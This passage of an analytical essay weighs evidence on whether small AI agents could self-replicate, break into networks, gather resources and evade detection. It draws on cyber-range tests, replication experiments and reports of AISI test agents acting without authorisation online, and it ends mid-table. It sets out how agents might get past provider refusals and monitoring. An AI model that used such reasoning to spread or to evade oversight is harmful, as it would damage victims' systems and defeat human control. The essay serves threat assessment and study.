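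AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole company range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company range in 3 of 10.

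AISI states that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and that the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Each attempt also began with access to the network. The results are relevant to the argument from compounding errors, because they show that frontier models can complete long chains of steps on weakly defended networks, but they hardly test brittleness.

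A rough calculation shows how much defenders might matter. If a model completes all 32 steps of an attack in 60 percent of its attempts without defenders, adding a 1 percent chance at each step of a response that ends the attack would lower the completion rate to about 43 percent. A 5 percent chance would lower it to about 12 percent. Finding out which figure is closer to the truth would require running the ranges with defenders. AISI said it was adding active defences, but as of late October 2026 its blog did not appear to include any results from a defended range.

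Frontier models may not keep their lead on such tests for long. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Both open-weight models are far too large for a consumer graphics card, so the result is little evidence about low-compute models.

### Tests with live defenders

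*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in the same network. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own equipment. Defenders knew the network's layout and had its administrators' passwords. On the company and military ranges in the table below, they also got a 30-minute head start.

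The first two rows of the table show the number of flags, which are markers hidden on the machines, for the setups that protected every machine. The last two rows show the number of machines under the attacker's full control.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
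| Company range | 11 of 13 in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 in about 12 hours | 11 of 13 in just under 5 hours |
| Military range | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over five sessions | 0 of 15 in about 7 hours | 0 of 15 in just under 5 hours |

Several of the zeros in these figures are weaker evidence for the defence than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders made every server unreachable before the attacker could get established. This also locked out everyone who needed the servers, so a real company could not do it for long. A defender on a single machine in that network made almost no difference, and the attacker still captured between 18 and 21 flags.

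On the military range, the fall from 16 machines taken to zero also exaggerates the defence's success. The attacker needed five sessions to take those 16 machines without a defender, and one session of about four hours took only three. Losing no machines in seven hours is still a good result for the defence. The Opus defender responded to the attacker's actions. It detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, and the attacker spent the remaining six hours failing to get round the blocks. The alias2-mini defender put many of its defences in the wrong place, and the researchers credit its success mostly to strong passwords and other protections that the range already had.

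On the company range, the attacker won against both defenders. The Opus defender changed the passwords, which roughly tripled the time the attack took, but it left the monitoring system poorly protected, and the attacker used that system to learn a new administrator password. The alias2-mini defender spotted the attacker sooner, after about 20 minutes instead of two hours, but then locked itself out of its own machine. Each combination of models on these ranges had only one run, and some of the researchers work for the companies that supply alias2-mini and the ranges. Even so, the results support a cautious version of the skeptics' claim, that defenders can slow or stop a strong attacker, but only if they are careful.

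*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet et al., 2026) compared fixed defensive rules with a system that combined rules and a language model. The tests ran seven attack chains on two live networks that included both office computers and industrial equipment. In the combined system, the rules dealt quickly with familiar threats, while the language model looked for patterns across machines and over time. In one attack, the rules alone lost all five protected assets, and the combined system lost none. In another, the rules kept ending the intruder's session and the intruder kept logging back in, until the language model blocked the stolen credential.

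The study by Boboila and colleagues is good evidence that a defender who adapts can stop attacks that a fixed obstacle lets through. Its attackers had fallbacks when something failed, but it left out attackers who change their methods after studying the defender, which Boboila and colleagues call an open problem. The defence also needed software to condense the security records before a language model read them. Giving a model the raw records would have cost an estimated $37 million a year, and even the best model they tried could not have kept up.

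No published test seems to have put a capable low-compute attacker, such as the Toronto worm, against a live defender on a realistic network. The live attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* ran on a frontier model, because alias2-mini captured almost no flags as an attacker, even on undefended networks. Ghifiardi's agents were small enough, but they attacked a toy target.

### Absent defenders and late patches

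The simplest reply to the brittleness argument is that most targets have no active defender. Households don't watch the traffic of their cameras or routers, and many small firms have nobody assigned to read security alerts. For an agent that can choose its victims, the relevant number is how many undefended machines it can reach, and that number is large. A later defender may still help everyone at once, for instance when a manufacturer sends out a security update, but this takes time.

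Patches are a slow form of adaptation because they work only after owners install them. Guan and colleagues note that a patch for the flaw behind two destructive worms in 2017 had been available for months before either worm struck. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines get a patch every 30 days. After five days, the time the Toronto worm took to reach half of its network, 89 percent of them are still vulnerable. If half get a patch every three days instead, about 31 percent are. Automatic updates can therefore change the outcome considerably, even though no one is defending the individual machine.

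Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploited was enough to stop them. Guan and colleagues argue that this would not be enough against an agent that chooses an attack for each machine, because it could look for other ways in. They also think such an agent would change the economics of attack. Expert teams could tailor an attack to a particular system, but the expense was justified only for valuable targets. Worms reached many systems but could exploit only the flaws they came with. An agent that tailors attacks cheaply could reach many systems and choose a suitable attack for each.

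### When both sides adapt

This weakens the claim that one countermeasure stops every copy, but doesn't refute it. Copies that use different attacks can still share a model and its tendencies. Unlike a patch, which blocks a particular attack, a decoy may exploit one of these tendencies, such as trusting a password found in a convenient place, whichever attack the agent is using. The decoys in Roh and colleagues' experiment usually caught ARTEX even when the defender had failed to predict where the real flaw was.

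An agent's habits can be easier to change than the Go results suggest. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found that AI agents correctly identified 97 percent of decoys when their instructions explained the signs of a decoy, compared with 19 percent when they didn't. Go programs needed retraining to fix a blind spot, and even that failed, whereas an attacker can rewrite an agent's instructions in minutes. A decoy that fools unsuspecting agents may therefore fail against the next version.

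Much then depends on which side adapts faster. The Toronto worm made hundreds of calls to its model for each target, which gives a defender who has noticed it plenty of time to respond. In July 2026, AISI's own test agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one task. AISI's security team contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but harm can occur before discovery. Some intruders are also much faster than the worm. Boboila and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's first access and its move to a second machine, with a fastest case of 27 seconds.

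Defenders can use AI before an attack as well as during one. AISI's staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of a staging version of their research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Defenders have an advantage over cheap heuristic agents because a company can pay for a frontier model to protect its network, while these agents by definition run on much smaller models. Only organisations that use frontier models this way benefit. A defence that reacts quickly will also sometimes hit the wrong target. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent ignored the password it was supposed to use, took the bait and lost its access.

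### Which targets the argument protects

The brittleness argument is weakest for home devices. Nobody watches most of them, patches arrive late or never, and an agent that fails on one camera can move to the next. These devices are protected mainly by fixed obstacles, such as a unique password from the factory. Such obstacles can be very effective, as when Ghifiardi's smaller agent lost its only way in, but they don't depend on the agent being brittle.

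Company networks vary widely in how well they can resist a cheap agent. A firm that monitors its machines, separates the parts of its network and responds within an hour has a good chance, since similar measures slowed or stopped a frontier attacker in some tests. A small firm without security staff is closer to a household. Even good defences don't guarantee safety. Boboila and colleagues describe how AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and moved through its internal systems over a weekend, though those agents used frontier models. According to Roh and colleagues, criminals and spies were also using ARTEX against real organisations within weeks of its release, and in some cases gained privileged access within hours.

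The attacker's plan matters as much as the company's defences. An agent meant to disrupt ten thousand companies can skip every one that resists, so the average quality of defence matters more than the best, but if the plan depends on attacking one particular bank, the agent has to beat that bank's defenders.

The argument should be strongest for critical systems, such as power grids and water plants. An agent usually has to get through the office network before it can reach the industrial equipment, which gives defenders more than one chance to notice it. Boboila and colleagues also point out that operators can observe the physical process directly, but have to infer an intruder's progress through office computers from indirect signs. However, not every critical system is well defended. Some plants have no separate industrial network or no staff to watch it, and a small water company may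 have only one part-time technician. A frontier model has already completed AISI's industrial range with nobody defending it.

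## Whether the hard steps need frontier models

Even when nobody is defending a neglected router, an agent still has to be able to take it over and use it. The third premise of the skeptical argument is that a catastrophic plan contains at least one hard step that low-compute models can't do reliably, however often they try. Even where that is true, a small agent may get the step done with help from a larger model or a person. Whether that is enough for the plan to work depends largely on how often the agent needs help.

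### Three forms of dependence

Dependence is continuous if the agent must keep calling a large model while it works. It is one-off if a large model or a person makes something once, such as a program or a set of instructions, and small agents then reuse it without further help. It is absolute if nothing made in advance is enough, because every new case needs work the small model can't do.

A heuristic agent can follow instructions that a large model wrote in advance when a step is predictable. When each action depends on responses that nobody can predict, the agent has to be a large model itself or stay in contact with one. Similarly, a traveller who doesn't speak the language can buy a train ticket with a phrasebook, but would need an interpreter on the phone to cross-examine a witness, because the questions depend on the answers.

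An agent that continuously depends on a large model gives other people many chances to intervene. Suppose the company serving the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing and blocking the agent at each call. An agent that makes two calls avoids being blocked 99.8 percent of the time. An agent that makes 1,000 calls does so 37 percent of the time, and one that makes 5,000 calls less than 1 percent. Occasional help also costs less than continuous help. If somebody spends $10,000 to have a frontier model write a program and 100,000 small agents use it, the help costs ten cents per agent.

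The skeptical argument is therefore strong where dependence on a frontier model is continuous or absolute, but weak where it is one-off, because the frontier model may have finished its part months before any harm begins. Most tests measure whether a small model can do a step from scratch, but an attacker only needs the step to be done, whether or not the small model does it.

### Agents that must keep calling a large model

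TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes an agent of this kind that Anthropic's researchers warn about. The agent has no model of its own, but steals people's login details for commercial AI services and sends its requests to those services. This lets it run almost anywhere, but the provider sees every request and can close the account.

The forum post *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents that copy only their instructions and files and keep using frontier models. One reply in the discussion is that such an agent can switch models almost as easily as it can change its prompt. If so, an agent banned by one provider would move to the next, and stopping it would require several companies to recognise it as the same agent.

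A group can run a large open-weight model without going through a model provider. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters. Quantized to half a byte each, they take up 372 gigabytes, so the model needs at least five datacenter processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the two dollars an hour used earlier, five processors cost about $7,300 a month, which a criminal group could afford. The company renting out the processors could still cut the group off, but it would normally see only that a customer was running a popular model, not the content of the requests.

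Some attackers might use a model already on the victim's computer. *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes a malware prototype that worked without outside infrastructure, after some human help. Its developers conceded that most computers have neither a language model installed nor a chip powerful enough to run one, which limited the technique to high-end workstations and a new class of PC with dedicated AI hardware.

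### Anthropic's experiments with home devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a replicator needs a datacenter. Zhou and Freeman work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. They tested the parts of a possible replicator separately and did not build a complete one.

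One experiment tested whether a small model could get inference running on unfamiliar hardware, which required installing the necessary software and getting a model to answer requests. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters and fits on a laptop, succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. The types included small Nvidia boards, Apple computers, servers and a gaming PC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. This is a real gain in flexibility over conventional malware, which generally needs a programmer to prepare a version for each kind of machine.

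Another experiment tested how much computing very cheap hardware can supply. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. This mixture-of-experts model has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion per token, so it needs the memory of a 26-billion-parameter model and roughly the arithmetic of a 4-billion-parameter one. Even with heavy quantization, the parameters take up 13 gigabytes. Each box had only 4 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers split the model into pieces, and the boxes had to pass intermediate results over the network for every token.

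Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, 200,000 tokens take

200,000 / 0.39 ≈ 513,000 seconds, or about six days

That amount of text is realistic for the job. Anthropic estimated that Gemma4-26B-A4B would need 71 to 150 hours on TV boxes to set up inference on a new machine, or about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens at the measured speed. It estimated 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model. A gaming card running at 50 tokens a second would produce 200,000 tokens in a little over an hour, so the delay comes from the TV boxes, not from small models as such.

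A smaller model can run quickly on cheap hardware, but it is less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, where it wrote about 13 tokens a second. He gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for any others. When he asked it to turn on the garage light, which wasn't on the list, it produced a command to do so. The 4-billion-parameter version would not fit alongside the board's normal work. This was one evening's test with six prompts, but it illustrates the tradeoff between size and capability among the smallest models.

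Zhou and Freeman's remaining experiment tested spreading between devices. They set up eight emulated Android devices, each with a maintenance port left open without a password. GLM-5.2 had to reach a device, transfer files, start an inference server and move on. It completed the sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, however. It is more than a terabyte in size, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Switching off the server would presumably have stopped the spread, because the other results suggest the small models could not have carried on alone. No other open-weight model in the study completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

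The researchers also let the weaker models ask a larger one for help, but the weaker models made little meaningful use of this option. This is evidence against the idea that small agents could handle the routine work and consult a frontier model only when stuck. An agent would have to detect that it is stuck and describe the problem well, and a model that overlooks its own mistakes won't do either. The arrangement worked better with the large model in charge. But if a large model supervises every device, the devices depend on it continuously, and the skeptics' argument is strongest in that case.

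The test conditions were also generous. Saxton notes that the researchers treat the results as an upper bound because of the open port, and he quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, called the method of entry trivial. He thought the idea of AI adapting malicious software to new devices was novel, but said Anthropic hadn't shown it "in a compelling way".

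Anthropic forecasts that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability on these simplified tests by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman based the forecast on the historical rate of improvement in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027, though he said Anthropic may know more than he does. By late November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test in which a model with under 30 billion parameters completed Anthropic's sequence alone, though small models had done quite similar things in other tests.

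### Other tests of small models

Researchers at Fudan University started this line of work with *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), which reported that two open-weight models with roughly 70 billion parameters could create live, separate copies of themselves. The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* objects that there were few trials and that the task was rather trivial, since it amounted to copying a running system to another place in about 30 steps of a kind language models do well. In March 2025, the Fudan group tested 32 systems, and 11 replicated themselves. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer.

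At about the same time, AISI tested a broader set of skills with RepliBench, an evaluation of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources and a model's parameters, installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there for a long time. Five frontier models succeeded at many components, but AISI concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of replication. The two results are consistent, because making one copy on a cooperative machine is a small part of what a replicator in the real world would have to do.

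The Palisade Research experiment mentioned earlier was closer to real self-replication. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, find a model's files, install them there and start a working copy with the same instructions. According to the abstract, reproduced in *[Linkpost] Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33 percent of the time on a single datacenter processor, while the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 6 to 19 percent of the time. When frontier models had to install a Qwen model instead of themselves, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 33 percent, the same as the 27-billion-parameter model.

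A third Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, took full control of the server in 9 of 25 runs but never produced a working copy. It uses only 3 billion parameters per token, while the 122-billion-parameter model uses 10 billion and the 27-billion-parameter model apparently uses all of them. Across the three models, success rose with the number of parameters in use, not with total size. Three models from two generations are too few to establish a rule, and even if the 35-billion-parameter model had a 20 percent chance of finishing once it controlled the server, it would fail all nine times about 13 percent of the time. Still, the results suggest that total size alone may be a poor guide to what a model can do.

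Palisade's success with a 27-billion-parameter model is consistent with Anthropic's failures. Anthropic's test required a chain of eight successes, and at 33 percent each, an agent that could not retry would complete the chain about once in 7,000 tries. The devices also differed, since Palisade's target was a server that could run the model, while Anthropic's agents had to get inference working on emulated consumer devices.

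The latest evidence is *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026). It gave many models the same prompt, asking for a program that could reproduce itself, and counted a program as successful only if a copy of its copy also worked. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, two of the seven open-weight models tested with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers also ran eighteen heavily quantized models with up to 30 billion parameters locally, and none produced a working replicator.

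The paper concludes that models small enough to run locally can't yet write the means of their own replication, but that depends on what counts as local. Qwen3.6 27B takes up about 14 gigabytes when quantized, which a good gaming card can hold, but the researchers used it through an online service. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it would have passed in quantized form. Many of the local models were also older. Some luck affected the results too, since Qwen3.8 27B failed despite its higher version number.

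| Test | What the model had to do | Smallest success | Notable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2025 | Make one live copy of itself | 14 billion parameters | 21 of 32 systems |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | Break into a vulnerable server and start a working copy | 27 billion, in 33% of runs | 35 billion (3 billion in use), in all 25 runs |
| Zhou and Freeman | Spread a small model across eight emulated devices | 744 billion, in 4 of 5 trials | All other open-weight models, when working alone |
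| *Self-Replicating Language Models* | Write a program whose copies can copy themselves | 27 billion | All 18 models run locally |

Qwen3.6 27B passed both tests for which the table lists 27 billion parameters as the smallest successful model size. It is a low-compute model by the definition used here, though near the upper limit. A skeptic who says replication itself is the hard step therefore has a weak case in simple, undefended settings. For a long chain of unfamiliar devices, the claim had not been refuted as of November 2026, but a forecast with about a month left to run predicted that it would be.

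### What somebody can make once and reuse

These tests mostly measure whether a model can work out how to replicate, which an agent given a finished method doesn't need to do. In the discussion under the forum post *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, which shares its title with the first Fudan paper, one commenter points out that an ordinary computer virus could carry a language model. The virus would do the copying by fixed instructions, so the model wouldn't need to know how. The commenter concludes that replication alone can't be the threshold that matters, and that the model has to make the virus better at spreading or do harm once it arrives.

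Small models often fail at steps that somebody else could prepare for them. In Palisade's main set of runs with open-weight models, the agent gained full control of the target in 64 percent of runs. It then handed over to a second agent, which had to find the model's files, and only 26 percent of runs got past that point. More runs ended there than at the break-in, and an accurate note of where the files were might have saved many of them.

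Anthropic's 9-billion-parameter model set itself up on new devices more reliably when it had notes written by earlier copies of itself. At the success rates given earlier, 45 percent without notes and 61 to 84 percent with them, the chance of eight successful setups in a row without a retry rises from about 0.2 percent to between 2 and 25 percent. In this case, the help didn't have to come from a frontier model. The Toronto worm's harness, which includes a library of guidance, is a more elaborate form of the same help.

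Reuse also changes how fast a slow agent could spread. Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices, about as many as the criminal network Kimwolf had at its peak, would take some 6,300 agent-years even at 28 hours per device. The copies would share that work, so the spread would take less calendar time. Anthropic estimated that two million boxes could host about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, at 15 boxes each. Getting from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings. If a copy spent 71 hours working out the setup for each of the 15 boxes needed for a new copy, one doubling would take 44 days and all 17 about two years. If it instead spent 71 hours on one box, saved the method and applied it to 14 identical boxes in almost no time, the 17 doublings would take about 50 days.

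Both figures assume that there are always more vulnerable boxes and that nobody interferes, so a real attacker would do far worse. But reusing a solution cuts the time by a factor of 15 without a more capable model. The gain in computing power, at least, would be modest. Anthropic estimates that two million boxes would supply as much inference as about 40 Nvidia H100 datacenter chips, which would rent for $80 an hour in total at $2 per chip.

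Distillation is a less visible kind of one-off help, and no provider can revoke it. A distilled model runs without the frontier model it needed for training, so whether it "needs" a frontier model is partly a question of wording.

Bailey expects more capable AI to "redistribute" the work of building networks of hijacked devices and to change the economics of attack and defence. Mirai, a program that spread through home routers and cameras in 2016, already ran on several types of chip, but people had to prepare it for each type. This history supports both sides, because the need for human work limited how far Mirai could adapt, but a finite amount of that work was enough for it to spread.

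One-off products wear out. A program that exploits a flaw stops working on patched machines, and a setup method may fail after an update. The attacker then needs a replacement, so a defender who adapts can bring one-off dependence closer to continuous dependence. If each request for a replacement carried a 1 percent chance that the provider catches the attacker, an attacker whose products last 30 days would have about an 11 percent chance of being caught in a year. If each product lasted a day, the chance would be about 97 percent. The elite exploits that GovAI called the main bottleneck for highly damaging worms are one-off products of this kind. Small agents may never be able to discover one, but they could use one until enough machines were patched.

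Providers can also refuse requests to write the program. In the November test of replicator programs, the only outright refusal came from the provider's content filter for Claude Opus 5.5. But if refusal fails even once, the attacker has the program. Refusals also stop working once an open-weight model can write the program, because the user can run that model without the filter.

### How fast the gap closes

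How long that takes depends on the lag between frontier models and open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that open-weight models reached the frontier's general capability about three months late on average. AISI's cyber comparison in July 2026, described in the previous section, put GLM-5.2 and another large open-weight model four to seven months behind. By these figures, a frontier provider's refusal to help with a hard step delays access to that help by roughly half a year.

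Open-weight models can be large, and GLM-5.2 has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest low-compute model. The lag of large open-weight models behind frontier models is the right measure for one-off dependence, where an attacker can rent processors for a week, make the product and stop paying. For an agent that has to do the hard step itself on a victim's machine, the relevant lag is that of models small enough to run on consumer hardware.

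In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. It based this estimate on general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and user preference, and warned that developers may tune small models to benchmarks, so the lag in real use could be longer. No similar estimate seems to exist for cyber tasks or for long tasks of any kind.

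The rate at which models shrink gives another way to estimate the lag. Puri found that the size needed for a fixed benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. A Chinese group studying what it calls the densing law found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every three and a half months, which is almost the same rate. If the size needed falls tenfold a year, then

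months to shrink = 12 × log₁₀(size now / target size)

Counting from July 2026, a 30-billion-parameter model would match the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 in about 17 months, around the end of 2027. A 9-billion-parameter model would match it in about 23 months, around the middle of 2028.

Those dates are a year or more later than Anthropic's forecast. Epoch's lag gives dates much closer to the forecast. If GLM-5.2 matched the closed frontier of roughly December 2025 to March 2026, and consumer-size models follow the frontier by six to twelve months, they should reach GLM-5.2's level between June 2026 and March 2027. The shrinking-size estimate may be too late because it assumes that the replication test needs all of GLM-5.2's ability. If a 300-billion-parameter model is enough, the wait for a 30-billion-parameter equivalent falls to 12 months, or about July 2027, which agrees with Canal's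 guess. The benchmark-based estimates may be too early because replication takes many steps, and Sinha and colleagues found that models equally good at one step differed greatly in how long they could continue.

Training is also becoming more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This rate is harder to apply here because the gains reduce training compute more directly than they reduce the size of the finished model. But developers can use the saved compute to train a small model for longer, which gives users a better model on the same graphics card.

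Estimates of how long small models take to match a given level of frontier ability range from about six months to two years. A skeptic may be right that a certain step needs a frontier model, but that may stop being true before a law written in response takes effect. Small models can pass a fixed threshold even if they always remain far behind the frontier, which is also advancing.

### Steps that nobody can prepare in advance

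A skeptic can best resist this erosion by pointing to steps where dependence on frontier models is absolute, but these are not always the steps that sound hardest. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software may take a frontier model or a team of experts, but the result is information that one agent can pass to a hundred thousand others. The same is true of a design, a plan or a well-written harness. Much of the work in a catastrophic plan that seems to require genius would therefore need such help only once.

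Written instructions can't cover steps that require a response to something nobody could foresee. An agent that has to keep a suspicious official talking for three weeks can't use a script, because the official's questions depend on the agent's answers. An agent facing a defender with a frontier model has to cope with countermeasures that are newer than its instructions. The same may be true of physical work that goes wrong in unfamiliar ways, because a written procedure doesn't give an agent the skill to recover when the procedure fails.

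Even these steps require a frontier model only as of a given date, because small models' live judgement is also improving. The steps may also be less common than the skeptical argument requires. An agent that attacks thousands of neglected machines can skip any machine that calls for a response it hasn't prepared, so it might cause damage at the legal threshold without any of these steps. A plan to kill ten million people would be much harder to arrange without them, and if even a few were spread over several months, a small agent would need access to a large model throughout. But the evidence for this is thin. The published tests have concentrated on replication and break-ins, where much of the method can be written down, and nobody seems to have compared small and frontier models on the steps where it can't.

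## Whether gathering resources is easy to detect

The fourth premise of the skeptical argument is that a catastrophic plan takes more resources than the agent has at the start. Skeptics add that gathering these resources is easy to notice. They expect that if an agent tries to get a larger model, computing power, money, accounts or access, a cloud provider, bank or network engineer will stop it before it gets very far.

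### From a trace to a removal

"Easy to detect" can mean that the agent leaves a trace, that someone notices the trace, that someone works out what caused it, or that someone removes the agent. These can happen at different times, as they do with a slow leak under a kitchen floor. The water meter records the leak from the first hour, but nobody looks at the meter until the bill arrives. The household may then blame long showers for another month. Even after a plumber finds the pipe, the leak continues until somebody takes up the floor.

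The skeptical case requires all four stages to happen before the agent does serious harm. The time each stage takes adds up, and the chances of success multiply, so if each stage has a 90 percent chance of success, all four succeed about 66 percent of the time. Errors therefore compound for defenders too, although an active agent keeps leaving traces, which gives them more than one chance.

Recording a trace is much easier than noticing it, because ordinary customers also do odd things. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom run a rogue agent, and its alarm flags all ten along with 1 percent of everyone else. The provider gets about 10,000 alarms, of which ten are real. If its staff can check only 300, chosen at random, they will probably miss all ten.

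### Who is in a position to notice

| What the agent gathers | Usual trace | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | An account, payments, heavy use | The cloud provider |
| Stolen computing power | Large downloads, unusual traffic, a slow device | The network operator, sometimes the device's owner |
| Money | Transfers, new accounts, complaints from victims | Banks and payment companies |
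| Accounts | Sign-ups, unfamiliar logins, surprise bills | The company that runs the service, the rightful user |
| Access to a system | Login records, changed settings | The system's owner |

Banks keep some of the best records, and in most countries they must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. Even so, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1 percent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. But the people who own that money can open accounts in their own names, so an agent with no legal identity would have a harder time.

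A cheap agent may not need much money, though. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's researchers suggest that a self-spreading agent could cover its running costs by selling its model's output on a freelancing site. Two million hijacked TV boxes have about as much computing power as 40 datacenter chips, which would be worth about $700,000 a year at the rental price used earlier, or 35 cents per box. A payment company might not notice such a small sum, but it would also be a small budget for a plan that requires expensive purchases.

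Owners of household devices are badly placed to notice when their devices are misused. KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes XCPE, a botnet (a network of devices under someone else's control) of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. The boxes came with malicious software that rented out their owners' internet connections and faked advertising views. They presumably still worked as TV boxes, so their owners had little reason to suspect a problem. Google blames the manufacturer, Videostrong, and according to Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026), the software shipped across many models and brands for years. It also got through the security tests that Google requires of certified devices.

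### What agents managed to obtain in tests

The UK AI Security Institute's replication test, RepliBench, included tasks on getting money and computing power. *RepliBench* reports that the frontier models of early 2025 did best at obtaining computing power. They could navigate providers' websites, choose suitably sized servers and handle cryptocurrency payments. One task was to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated checks by email and text message. The models also had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money.

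The models failed completely at the identity check, which required them to produce a photograph of a made-up identity document and a matching selfie. AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers to using ordinary financial services without human help. The models also struggled to set up copies of themselves that would keep running.

In RepliBench, AISI measured how often a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best model did so more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups. If attempts are independent, a success rate of about 6.7 percent per attempt is enough to reach that threshold. Nine failures have no consequences at a simulated bank, but nine rejected applications with forged papers could attract attention at a real one. RepliBench is therefore good evidence about whether models can obtain resources, but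 very little evidence about whether anyone would catch them.

Skeptics shouldn't rely too heavily on the failed identity check. AISI expected the result to improve substantially because better image generators had appeared since the tests. The tests also used what were then frontier models, but if consumer-size models trail the frontier by six to twelve months, as Epoch AI estimated from general benchmarks, the best small models of late 2026 may be able to do much of what those models did.

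Later tests show rapid progress, at least in copying. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate in Palisade Research's test environment rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81 percent rate, though it installed a smaller model instead of itself. In another run, an agent based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 left copies on computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving within a region, but Palisade points out that anyone trying to shut it down would have to deal with several jurisdictions.

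### Speed and visibility

TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers see a tradeoff between stealth and speed that favours defenders. A self-spreading agent that carries its own model sends files of several gigabytes to new devices, and machines that normally have no contact start exchanging data. The faster the agent spreads, the more of this traffic it creates each day. In Tom's Hardware's view, the traffic would make the activity very easy to detect.

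Gathering resources seems easy to detect at a company that monitors its network, but it's less clear for households. The 26-billion-parameter model that Anthropic split across 15 TV boxes takes up less than one gigabyte per box. A TV box can download that much by streaming twenty minutes of film, so the size of one download is a weak signal. Traffic between boxes is probably a better one, because boxes that share a model have to exchange data for every token, even when the agent isn't spreading.

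An agent also becomes easier to notice as it grows. Suppose that each time it copies itself, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone notices something is wrong. An agent that makes 100 copies has a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed. For an agent that makes 133,000 copies, the number Anthropic estimates two million boxes could host, that chance falls to about one in 600,000. The skeptics are almost certainly right that somebody would notice that many copies, but detection is least likely at the beginning, when the agent would be easiest to remove.

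An agent that spreads slowly has to copy itself just as many times to reach a given size, and ordinary events have more time to remove copies. People restart their devices, install updates, move house and throw old hardware away. How much this limits the agent depends on how fast it copies itself compared with how fast it loses copies.

### How fast removal has to be

The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that even a slow network could keep growing if its devices infected enough others. Let d be the number of days in which the copies would double if nobody removed any, and L the average number of days a copy survives. Then

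growth rate per day = ln(2) / d − 1 / L

The population shrinks if L is less than d / ln(2). For copies that double every two days, the limit is 2 / 0.693, or about 2.9 days, because each copy makes about 0.35 new copies a day and so takes an average of 2.9 days to replace itself.

The table starts with 100 copies that would double every two days.

| Average survival of a copy | Copies after 30 days |
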